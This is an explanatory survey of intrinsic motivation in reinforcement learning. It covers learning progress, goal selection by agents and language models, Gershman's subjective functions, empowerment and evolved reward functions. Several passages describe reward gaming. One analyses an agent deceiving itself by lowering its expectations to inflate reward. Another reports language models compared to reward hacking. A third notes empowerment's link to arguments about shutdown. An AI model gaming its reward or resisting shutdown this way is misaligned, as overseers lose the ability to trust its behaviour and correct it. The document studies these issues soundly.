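An agent rewarded for error gets the most reward by staying with the noise. If it is rewarded for progress instead, it gets reward only from the learnable activity, and less each round. As long as it doesn't forget, its total progress there can't exceed 0.25, the error it started with, so eventually it does better elsewhere.

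In symbols, learning progress after t tries at an activity is

$$LP(t)=\bar E(t-\tau)-\bar E(t)$$

where Ē is the average of the most recent errors on that activity and τ is how many tries back the comparison goes. The Sony robot typically averaged about 25 errors and compared the result with the average 15 tries earlier.

To use this formula, the robot has to group its errors by activity without being given a list of activities. If it groups them wrongly, the noisy television problem returns in a new form. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, imagine a robot in front of a screen of static. It predicts badly with its eyes open and perfectly with them closed. If it compares each error with the previous one, closing its eyes counts as a big improvement, so it will keep opening and closing them forever.

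The robot's program therefore divides experience into regions. Each record in its memory holds the sensor readings, the action and the readings that followed. All records start in one region. When a region holds too many (50 in the 2004 version), the program splits it in two at a value of one sensor or action setting, chosen to make the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own list of past errors and its own predictor, which finds the most similar past record and forecasts the same outcome. Before acting, the robot generates some candidate actions, finds the region each falls in, and takes the action whose region has shown the most progress recently. About a third of the time it acts at random instead.

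### From looking to biting to bashing

The AIBO on the mat could not walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. It chose each action by setting five numbers: the pan and tilt of the head, the strength and angle of the bash, and the depth of the crouch. Three binary sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to predict the three sensor values that would follow each action. It started with no information about the toys, or even about the link between turning its head and seeing something new.

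In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot began with random movement, then stopped biting and bashing and mostly looked around. Next it bit in all directions, usually at nothing, and then bashed just as aimlessly. It went back to looking, now around one of the toys, as it learned how the toy entered and left its view. It then bit the toy that could be bitten, often successfully, and finally bashed the toy that could be bashed. The order roughly follows the number of settings each action involves, with two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

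Since each run took hours, they trained a simulation on several thousand recorded actions and repeated the experiment 200 times. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of repeated successful bashing in 78%. Only 34% of runs followed the full sequence, in which the robot looked first and went through aimless biting and bashing before the well-aimed kinds. In some runs the robot started bashing before biting, and in one it bashed the right toy before it had focused on anything else. The reward formula, body and toys were the same each time, so a designer could have predicted fairly well what the robot would learn to do, but not in what order.

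The result is easy to overstate because the programmers wrote the biting and bashing movements, and the robot learned where to aim them. The toys also returned to rest after every action, and the robot looked only one step ahead, so it never had to set up a situation to learn from later.

The play mat had no source of noise like the television either. Oudeyer and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a simpler simulation, where a wheeled robot made sounds and predicted its distance from a toy. The toy jumped to the robot at some pitches, which made the distance easy to predict. It stood still at others, so the distance depended on how the robot drove, and it moved at random at the rest. The robot concentrated on the easy pitches, then on the harder ones, and mostly avoided the random ones. It learned to predict the distance at the harder pitches about 2.6 times faster than a robot that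 acted at random, though the random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions because the curious one was still concentrating on the easy pitches.

### Why progress is hard to measure

The averages in the table above are free of noise, unlike a real agent's. If a sensor reads 0 or 1 at random, the robot's predictor, which copies an old outcome, is right half the time, and each squared error is either 0 or 1. With 25 such errors in each average, two averages taken 15 tries apart will typically differ by about 0.1 through luck alone, which is as large as the best real progress in the table. A lucky streak can therefore make noise look learnable until more practice corrects the mistake. An unlucky streak can make a learnable activity look unlearnable, and this mistake lasts longer because the robot then avoids the activity and returns to it only through random actions.

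The measure of progress also lags behind the robot's learning. After the robot stops improving, old errors stay in the averages for about 40 more tries, so the activity keeps producing reward. Ideally, the reward would depend on how much the agent will improve next, but most systems use past improvement as a stand-in, which can't predict improvement at an activity where the agent has made no progress yet.

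Forgetting also distorts the measure, because neural networks can lose one skill while practising another. If the error on the learnable activity climbs from 0.04 back to 0.15, progress is −0.11, and the agent avoids the activity just when it needs practice. If it does go back, it is rewarded a second time for learning the same thing, so an agent that keeps forgetting can keep collecting reward indefinitely. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region a separate predictor partly to prevent such forgetting. Other researchers take the absolute value of progress, so that getting worse attracts the agent as much as getting better. But lucky and unlucky streaks then no longer cancel out, so noise produces a little reward on average.

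Learning progress also takes a lot of computation to measure. Schmidhuber's version measures how much better the model predicts an observation after learning from it, which requires retraining the model and testing it again at each step. Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this retraining by using a sequence model on problems where outcomes depend only on the action. They hide one observation from the model and measure how much worse it predicts everything that came afterwards.

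In the earlier example, the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. The result of a second try of the handle carries one bit of surprise if the first try is hidden from the model and none if it isn't, so the first try earns one bit. A fair coin flip earns zero because hiding it changes no later prediction. The measure can fall short of the true information gain, because an agent that never touches the door again earns nothing for having tried it. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that on average the measure never exceeds the true gain, that Schmidhuber's version never falls below it, and that the gap closes as the agent collects more data.

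In their experiments, one agent chose where to sample an unknown function when some areas gave much noisier readings than others. Two more played code-breaking and potion-mixing games. In the games, an agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as the others as long as the feedback was reliable. With noisy feedback, it did worse than choosing actions at random in all three settings, while agents using either measure of progress still did well. However, the sequence models had an advantage because each had already trained on many environments of the same kind as the one in the test. That training also used random actions, and Elmoznino and colleagues expect the models to become less reliable as an agent learns to choose more informative actions.

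### Choosing among thousands of goals

Whereas the AIBO chose actions, an autotelic agent chooses goals. It sets itself a target, practises reaching it, and then picks another. Learning progress is easy to adapt to goals. The agent tracks how its success rate on each goal rises, instead of how its prediction errors shrink, and practises the goals where that rate is changing fastest.

The difficulty is the number of goals. An agent that takes goals in ordinary language may have many thousands, and it can't keep testing itself on all of them. If it updates its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, it misses the fact that learning to pick up a cup also helps with picking up a jug. Researchers have usually dealt with this by sorting the goals into groups by hand. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, had a small language model learn the grouping. The model reads a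 goal and predicts the agent's chance of success, C. Because it represents similar goals in similar ways, a result on one goal also shifts its predictions for others like it. The agent then compares the present prediction with one from an earlier copy of the model:

$$ALP(g)=\lvert C_{\text{now}}(g)-C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\rvert$$

If predicted success on "grow a plant" has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, the goal scores 0.2, and the agent practises it twice as often as a goal that scores 0.1. The agent picks all its goals at random at first, and a fifth of them at random later on.

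Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text world where the agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene with no water to grow the plants its prey eats. About 25 of the achievable goals involved growing a carnivore. After 500,000 attempts, the agent using MAGELLAN had reached at least 90% success in every category, which no other method did without hand-made groups of goals. A method with hand-made groups learned faster because all the impossible goals were in one group, so it could ignore them together.

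On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average. The error was 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the method with hand-made groups. MAGELLAN did worst on carnivores, with an error of 0.30. When the researchers replaced all the goals at a point where the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN's predictions gave it no advantage, because every new goal scored zero.

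Unlike on the play mat, learning progress here determines which goal the agent pursues. While the agent pursues that goal, the environment gives it a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Gaven and colleagues supplied the list of goals, so the agent chose what to practise and when, but didn't invent goals of its own.

### Gershman's subjective functions

The psychologist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks what rule an agent should use if it can pick any goal at all. Picking the goal with the highest expected reward fails, because the agent would keep choosing whatever is nearest and easiest. He proposes picking the goal that will turn out better than the agent expects. Let V be the discounted reward the agent will really get from pursuing a goal and V̂ its own estimate of that. The appeal of the goal is

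$$U=V-\hat V$$

The formula comes from adding up the agent's future reward prediction errors. At each step, the error is $\delta_t=R(s_t)+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is two steps away. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so V at the start is 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent's estimates are 0.2 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 0.7 at the goal, the errors are 0.25, 0.13 and 0.30. Discounted and added, they come to 0.61, which is 0.81 minus 0.2, because the estimates after the first cancel out.

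Once the agent has learned the route, V̂ is also 0.81 and the goal's appeal is zero. An impossible goal also has zero appeal. If the agent overrates a goal, with V at 0.3 and V̂ at 0.7, the appeal is −0.4 and the agent avoids the goal. Gershman's agent seeks only goals it underrates, which is the main difference from curiosity about sensor readings, where any error is rewarded.

Gershman wants a rule for choosing goals to meet five criteria. The rule should lead the agent to cover many goals without cycling among a few, and to move on quickly to goals it can achieve. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes. It should be hard for the agent to game by deceiving itself, and it should not depend on delicate choices about how to describe the agent's state.

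The formula does well on reuse, since ordinary reinforcement learning already computes these errors. On coverage it is half successful. The agent loses interest in goals it has mastered, and also in a goal that succeeds by pure chance half the time, once V̂ has settled at the right average. But a goal the agent cannot reach yet has a V of zero under its present policy, and probably a V̂ of zero as well, so the formula cannot distinguish it from an impossible one. To be drawn to such a goal, the agent would have to predict how well it could do after practice, which the formula gives it no way to do. An agent that avoids goals it has overrated also never finds out that its estimates were wrong. Gershman thinks this supports the theory as an account of people, who often avoid medical tests that might lower their hopes.

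Self-deception is the most interesting criterion, since an agent that chooses its own rewards might assign high rewards to everything. Gershman replies that V̂ would soon catch up with the inflated rewards, and they would lose their appeal. That holds if the agent can't keep raising them, but it doesn't rule out self-deception through lowered expectations. An agent that held V̂ at zero would find its mastered goal worth 0.81 every time.

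Gershman's defence here is a mixed version of the formula, $V-(1-\alpha)\hat V$, in which α sets how much the agent also cares about plain reward. He argues that an agent that slows its own learning to stay surprised will perform worse and lose reward. This isn't true in general. With α at 0.5, the honest agent gets 0.81 − 0.405, or about 0.41, from the mastered goal, while the self-deceiver still gets 0.81. Self-deception leaves the agent worse off only if it damages the agent's skill enough to cut V by about half. An agent that could keep its skill and falsify only its expectations would come out ahead for any α below 1. The formula therefore gives only partial protection, and the main safeguard is Gershman's separate assumption that V̂ stays frozen while the agent optimises, so the agent can't alter it.

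Gershman says the rule is robust to how the state is described, but he explicitly argues only that it meets the other four criteria. That robustness seems doubtful, because V̂ is an estimate based on the state description. He says the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm.

### Whose goals are they?

Oudeyer and colleagues call the situations where a robot is learning fastest its "progress niches", and they point out that these depend on the robot's body, its surroundings and the moment in its history. Two identical robots on identical mats will at some point be trying to do different things because they have had different experiences. In that limited sense, a robot that picks its own goals has goals that belong to it, unlike a robot given a programmed task.

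But a programmer wrote the rule for choosing them. This can't be decisive by itself, since people didn't choose their basic drives either, which evolution supplied. A stronger objection is that an agent rewarded only for learning progress values an activity only as a source of progress. Someone who loves the violin keeps playing after they stop getting better, but this agent would drop it. Every activity it takes up is a means to something else, which is not what psychologists mean by intrinsic motivation. Gershman's mixed formula comes a little closer, since a mastered goal keeps some of its value when α is above zero.

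Language models can choose goals without being given a formula for doing so. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five models choose which of six potions to brew, and compared them with 175 people who had played the same game. The people tried different potions, got 40% right while learning, and scored 64% on a surprise test of all six. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the learning phase but dropped sharply on the test, because they had found an easy recipe and kept repeating it. Gershman predicts this behavior for an agent that picks goals by expected reward. Molinaro and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, although the models were not offered a reward for correct potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much more as people do. The models were from 2025, and their results differed so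 much that little can be concluded about language models in general.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model much more freedom. They left 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with some blocks, a rock, a ring and no task. The agents climbed, built towers, held bowling matches and ran physics experiments. Cloos and colleagues note that in earlier systems of this kind "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". Their agents had no such signal, but they did have a file describing them as curious and easily bored. Five further agents ran without the file, though their training had still given them a character. Because nobody wrote down a rule for choosing goals, it is harder to say whose rule the agents follow, but that doesn't show the rule is their own. *LLM Agents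 Beyond Utility*, which covers a similar design, cautiously says that the agents' behaviour seems unbounded, "so it appears they are choosing their own goals".

The agents also had little to lose, because the island reset every hour. One accidentally threw its ring into the sea and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial, but the ring came back with the next reset.

Six of the agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the simulator's builders hadn't known. Agents also picked up false beliefs. One wrote in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead, and it built poor towers from then on. Because the agents stored what they learned as text, Cloos and colleagues could trace the poor towers to this belief and erase it, after which the towers got taller. Erasing another agent's notes on the mid-jump throw increased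 the time that agent needed to land a block on the island's highest point from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. An agent that stores what it has learned in neural network weights would be much harder to check this way.

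## Empowerment: measuring how much an agent can affect what it senses

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do next, unlike novelty, prediction error and learning progress, which depend on what it has seen or learned. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). The paper starts with examples where having options is useful even before knowing what to use them for: Othello players do well to seek positions with many available moves, high-ranking chimpanzees have more choice of mates, and people with money can do more things. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one formula that would express this for any body in any environment, without mentioning a task.

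### From actions to readings, in bits

Suppose an observer sees an agent's sensor reading and tries to work out which action the agent has just taken. If every action leads to a different reading, the observer always succeeds. If every action leads to the same reading, or if the readings are random, the observer learns nothing. Mutual information is the average amount that the reading reveals about the action. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely actions, and two bits settle a choice among four. In symbols:

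$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

Here H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later reading S′ before learning the action A, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. Mutual information is high when the readings vary a lot and the actions account for the variation.

It also depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always turns left transmits nothing, however many other actions it has. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the best case over all the ways of choosing actions:

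$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

The current state is s, and p(a) is the probability of each action. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a sender can reliably get through a channel each time it is used. Here the agent sends with its actions and receives with its sensors. For n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions fixed in advance, and S′ is the sensor reading after the last action.

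If nothing is random, capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. One example is a robot on a grid that can move in four directions or stay put, and that senses only its own position.

| Situation | Cells it can end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, one step | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner, one step | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open floor, two steps | 13 | 3.70 bits |
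| Corner, two steps | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

The one-step corner example shows the effect of taking the maximum. Three of the five actions leave the robot where it is, because two of the moves hit walls. If the robot chose all five equally often, it would stay in the corner 60% of the time, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. This rises to 1.58 bits if the robot chooses its actions so that it ends up in each of the three cells equally often. When the robot is switched off, its commands have no effect and its empowerment is zero, which is why empowerment comes up in arguments about shutdown.

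Randomness alone gives an agent no empowerment. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one to turn a light on and one to turn it off, and one press in ten does the opposite. The light then carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about which button was pressed, compared with 1 bit for a reliable switch. If half the presses go wrong, the light carries no information about the button, and empowerment is zero. An agent rewarded for surprise would prefer this random switch to the other two. Variety does increase empowerment when the agent controls it. A dial with 16 reliable positions gives 4 bits, more than a step on open floor, which is why Belikov's control-seeking agent stays beside its switch.

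### Potential influence and actual behaviour

A robot standing still in the middle of the floor has as much empowerment as one running around there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the measure concerns only potential influence. They also stress that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum, which are used only in the calculation, are not the agent's policy.

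A typical controller instead computes the empowerment of the state that would follow each possible action, and takes the action with the highest value. With a two-step horizon in an empty room, a robot controlled this way leaves the corner, walks until no wall is within two steps, and then has no reason to move further. If it acted on the probabilities that achieve the maximum at that spot, it would be equally likely to end up in any of 13 cells. Its reward for staying there doesn't fade over time, as a reward for learning progress would. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment isn't designed for exploring, and that an agent with plenty of control may have no reason to learn more about its surroundings, even if it knows very little about them.

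### Mazes, boxes and a balanced pole

Klyubin and colleagues first computed empowerment for every cell of a 10-by-10 maze. Over five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). Over ten steps, the cells with high empowerment were mostly those with a short average distance to every other cell, so a calculation covering only ten moves roughly identified the centre of the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how generally this holds, since a world can change completely just beyond the last step calculated.

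The same paper describes an agent on an open grid with a box. Away from the box, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits, corresponding to the 61 cells the agent could reach. When the box was fixed, it blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell to as low as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. The same formula therefore favoured avoiding the box in the first case, approaching it in the second and ignoring it in the third.

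In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin and colleagues went beyond mapping empowerment values and used them to control a cart with a pole hinged on top, a standard test problem. The controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. To calculate a state's empowerment, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points and recorded the pole's final angle in one of 101 bins. Beyond a critical tilt, empowerment dropped to zero because the pole would fall whatever the cart did. At each step, the controller chose the push that led to the state with the highest expected empowerment.

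The controller balanced the pole, although nobody had told it to. A pole leaning to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one, because it could end up at a slightly wider range of angles. The controller could not reach those states by its own pushes, so it kept the pole upright. The higher score for a leaning pole would have been hard to guess from the formula, and it might have mattered with a different cart.

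### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let an agent alter a world made of blocks, as in the video game Minecraft. The agent's 12 actions included picking up, placing and destroying blocks. Fifteen steps allow about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so the program tried 1,000 random sequences from each state under consideration and counted the different positions in which the agent ended up. The program estimated empowerment as the logarithm of that count.

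Three agents ran the same controller for 1,000 turns in a space of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks, with the lower five layers full of earth. One could climb a single block, one could not climb, and one could fly.

The climbing agent dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. The flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared out the middle of the earth. The agent that couldn't climb mostly did nothing, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could reach by digging, so it was in effect valuing options it would never use. A variant called sustainable empowerment counts only places from which the agent can return. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in the world it had shaped than it would have had in the other's, and you could have inferred how each agent moved from the way it left the blocks.

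Salge and colleagues then added lava, which permanently immobilized any agent that came next to it. In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It only compared the states one action ahead, so it had no plan to build a bridge. Holding a block near the lava already made more places reachable within 15 steps, and so did placing it.

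In another world the lava spread from a corner. Most often the agent put down a block and stood on it as an island. Sometimes it dug a cave and sealed the roof, and sometimes it stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The starting position was always the same, so these differences came only from the random choice of sample sequences. In about 50 trials the agent never died. Salge and colleagues concede that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept it alive, but they stress that one formula, with no term for lava, bridges or stairs, produced all of this behavior.

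The agent had an exact simulator of its world and could check what every action would lead to, so its record is less impressive than it sounds. But the experiment is the clearest case so far of a self-generated reward leading an agent to change its surroundings permanently. A designer could have predicted that the agent would gain room to move, but whether it did so with an island, a cave or a dam depended partly on chance.

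### Guessing the action from the outcome

Counting outcomes works when worlds are small and nothing is random. When outcomes are noisy, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all actions equally likely, measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average, makes the more distinctive actions more likely, and repeats until the empowerment estimate stops changing. The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon, since five actions allow almost ten million sequences of length ten. A continuous sensor reading without noise can carry unlimited information, so empowerment is infinite unless the designer assumes some noise.

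Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made larger problems feasible by giving the observer's guessing game to a neural network. The network q sees the state before and after and assigns a probability to each action sequence that might have come between. This gives a lower bound:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\; H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')\big]$$

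The right side is the variety of the agent's actions minus a penalty for poor guesses. For the light switch that fails one time in ten, with both buttons equally likely, the variety is 1 bit. A network that correctly gives the matching button a probability of 90% yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, the true value. A half-trained network that gives it only 70% yields 0.36 bits. Poor guesses can make the agent look less empowered than it is, but never more so on average. Training alternates between improving the guesses and shifting the action probabilities to raise the bound, with a limit that, according to *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), keeps the procedure from diverging.

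The bound may be far below the true value, and the gap is hard to estimate. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) cites a general result that lower bounds on mutual information need exponentially many samples to hold with high confidence for any distribution. So in a rich environment, an agent's estimate of its own empowerment depends partly on how good its guessing network is.

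Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, turned the same bound into a way of learning skills. They replaced fixed action sequences with options, which are policies that the agent follows for a while and that can react to what it sees on the way. *IR-VIC* (2019) sets out the procedure:

1. The agent draws an option ω at random.
2. It follows that option's policy from the starting state $s_0$ until the option ends, in state $s_f$.
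3. A network guesses from $s_0$ and $s_f$ which option the agent was following.
4. The agent receives a reward for being easy to guess:

$$r=\log_2 q(\omega\mid s_0,s_f)-\log_2 p(\omega\mid s_0)$$

If there are eight equally likely options and the network always identifies the right one with certainty, the reward is 3 bits. If two of the options end in the same place, the network can give each of them at most a 50% probability, and the reward for each drops to 2 bits. The agent therefore learns options that end in different places, without anyone specifying the places. Averaged over options, the reward is the logarithm of the number of options the network can tell apart, which is the empowerment of the starting state.

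However, skill discovery changes the agent's behaviour, because the agent has to carry out skills thousands of times to learn them, whereas the block-world agent only computed what it could do. Skill discovery is also limited in noisy worlds. Gregor and colleagues had a second version that used no explicit list of options. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that when outcomes are partly random, this version's reward is biased and training settles on fewer distinct outcomes than the agent could achieve.

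### Control and curiosity in one agent

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu also tested an agent rewarded only for empowerment in the grid where their information-seeking agent kept slipping from the ice into the lava. The empowerment agent never died and never left its starting state. The researchers call such places its "comfort zone".

Their setup probably made this worse. The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right, and the researchers computed empowerment over a single step, so its value was at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Almost any ordinary tile gives that much, so the agent had no reason to prefer one over another. The agent was also still learning its world model. Until it had tried actions on a tile, the model predicted the same spread of outcomes for all of them, as it would for a tile the agent couldn't control. Such an agent treats unfamiliar tiles as useless, whereas information gain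 rewards exploring them. This is a good reason to add the two, as Mantiuk and colleagues did for the agent that explored most of the grid with fewer deaths per discovery.

They repeated the comparison with an agent that learned its own compressed description of what it saw. This time the empowerment agent explored its starting room but never got through the gap to the rest of the grid. In further tests, agents trained on intrinsic reward alone and then had to reach goals in new layouts. Novelty and information gain did better in predictable worlds, and empowerment did better in random ones. Where walls moved at random, the information-seeking agent became fixated on them, while the empowerment agent kept moving to preserve its influence. Combining empowerment with information gain generally worked at least as well as either alone, although the benefit was smaller than with the simpler agent.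 The worlds were tiny, and the empowerment estimate for the learning agent assumed random actions instead of finding the maximum.

### Active inference and path occupancy

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that empowerment and two closely related forms of intrinsic motivation all reward variety, each under a different constraint.

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent has a model of its world that includes the observations it prefers, such as a normal body temperature. It favours plans with low expected free energy, which Kiefer writes as the sum of two terms:

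$$G=\text{risk}+\text{ambiguity}$$

Risk is the distance between the observations the agent expects from a plan and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the true state of the world. Kiefer cites an earlier result that empowerment is the special case in which all plans are equally risky, and reaches a similar conclusion by rewriting empowerment as a kind of free energy.

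The special case leaves out preferences, which are what make active inference attractive as an account of living things. An active inference robot could prefer a full battery for its own sake, whereas an empowerment robot would protect its battery only because a flat one would reduce its options within the period it looks ahead. But somebody has to supply the preferences, and Kiefer acknowledges that in computer models they work much like an ordinary hand-written reward.

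Maximum path occupancy drops the preferences and rewards variety directly. At each step the agent earns

$$\alpha H(A\mid s)+\beta H(S'\mid s,a)$$

where the first term is the variety of its own actions and the second is the randomness of what follows. The designer sets the weights α and β. The light switch shows how much depends on β. The table gives the reward in bits for one press, with α at 1 and both buttons equally likely.

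| Switch | Empowerment | Occupancy, β = 1 | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails one time in ten | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent is drawn to noise when β is 1 and matches empowerment in this example when β is −1. Kiefer describes negative β as an approximation to empowerment that departs from the spirit of the theory. It is only an approximation because it counts actions rather than their results. A robot in the corner of the grid with β at −1 could earn 2.32 bits by varying its five actions, even though two of them only bump into walls. The published experiments on path occupancy mostly used β = 0, which rewards only variety of action.

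Kiefer's most interesting objection is to the claim by supporters of path occupancy that their agents avoid dying because a dead agent stays in one state forever and receives no more reward. Kiefer replies that this is true only in toy worlds. When a real organism dies, it falls apart and disorder increases, so an agent that really valued entropy should find death attractive. Path-occupancy agents avoid death only because the designer has already separated the agent's actions from everything else and counts variety only while there is an agent to act.

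That seems right, and empowerment avoids the objection more easily. A dead agent's actions have no effect on its decay, however random the decay is, so the agent's empowerment is zero. Empowerment still depends on the same boundary between agent and world, since a designer has to decide what counts as an action and what counts as a sensor.

### What the designer still chooses

The formula for empowerment is task-independent, and researchers often describe empowerment itself that way. But to compute it, a designer has to choose a horizon, a set of sensors and a world model, and each choice can change what the agent does.

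With a horizon of one step, a robot in the middle of a 3-by-3 cell has the same empowerment as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps in the 10-by-10 maze, the robot can reach every cell from every other. Its empowerment is then log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, so it doesn't prefer any cell over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do anything has no reason to be in one place rather than another. Empowerment would also be the same everywhere if the robot could sense a record of all its past actions, because every sequence of actions would give a different reading wherever it stood.

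Choosing an agent's sensors is also close to choosing its goal. For the block-world agents, only their own final position counted, so they built things that helped them move. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent that also sensed nearby blocks might build a variety of other structures. In the pole experiment, only the pole's angle counted. If the cart's position had counted instead, the controller would have had little reason to keep the pole up, which weakens the claim that nobody told it to balance. Both cases meet Oudeyer and Kaplan's standard for an intrinsic reward, that the formula should ignore what the readings mean, but the designer's choice of readings can still build in a goal.

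Klyubin and colleagues proposed letting evolution make this choice instead. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), they point out that if sensors use up resources, selection for empowerment would remove the eyes of an animal that lives in total darkness. An animal that could make flashes of light would keep its eyes, even if the flashes were useless. Their 2008 simulations evolved sensors for an agent near a signal source. When the agent was up to 11 cells from the source, the best layout was a cluster of detectors that registered the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells on, it was an arc that registered only the direction. The researchers specified the signal, the possible detectors and the agent's moves, but not the layouts.

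Errors in an agent's world model can also distort its estimate of empowerment. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar place for a random one, it may overlook a place where it would have more control than anywhere else. Salge and colleagues raised this problem in 2014 but avoided it by giving their agent an exact model.

The agent's body can matter just as much. In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues describe a motorised pendulum controlled by empowerment. With a weak motor, it swung up and stayed upright, much as the cart balanced its pole. With a stronger motor, it could remain hanging at the bottom. They explain that a strong motor can reach all the relevant positions from there, so the pendulum no longer gains by first getting into a delicate position. This may be partly due to the fast approximation they used, which limits the motor's average power, whereas a real motor has a hard maximum.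 But the formula was the same in both cases, and an engineer who had tested only the weak motor would have expected the pendulum to stand up with the stronger one too.

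## Evolved reward functions: where an intrinsic reward comes from

Researchers wrote the formulas for novelty bonuses, prediction-error curiosity, learning progress and empowerment by hand, whereas natural selection produced a monkey's interest in puzzles, presumably because curious monkeys tended to leave more offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, imitated this process in simulation. They tested thousands of reward functions by letting agents learn from each one for a lifetime, and looked for the one whose agents scored highest on a separate measure they called fitness.

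### A search over reward functions

In symbols, the best reward function for an agent is

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here A is an agent with a fixed way of learning, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions it could have. M is an environment drawn at random from a range P. The history h records everything the agent observes and does while it learns from reward r. F turns the history into a fitness score, such as the number of meals eaten. The chosen reward function is the one with the highest average score over many lives in many environments.

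During its life, the agent learns how to get reward in one particular environment. The search over reward functions compares whole lives across environments, so it can capture what the environments have in common. The agent never learns directly from the fitness function F, much as an animal gets no signal of how many descendants it will eventually have.

One candidate reward function uses each increase in fitness as the reward. The best candidate therefore does at least as well on average, and the experiments tested whether it does better.

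### Water, boxes and worms

In one experiment, the agent lived in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

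The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every function that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, which the fitness measure ignores. Results peaked when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04, and some functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

Another experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and grab the prey on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent got the most reward by opening boxes, even empty ones. When food arrived, the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. It ran back and forth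 between them and ate from both. An agent rewarded for fitness alone mostly stayed near one box, waiting for it to close.

Opening empty boxes looks like play, and Singh and colleagues describe it that way. The search set the reward values, but the researchers had chosen what the reward could depend on, and they included the state of the boxes partly to make play possible.

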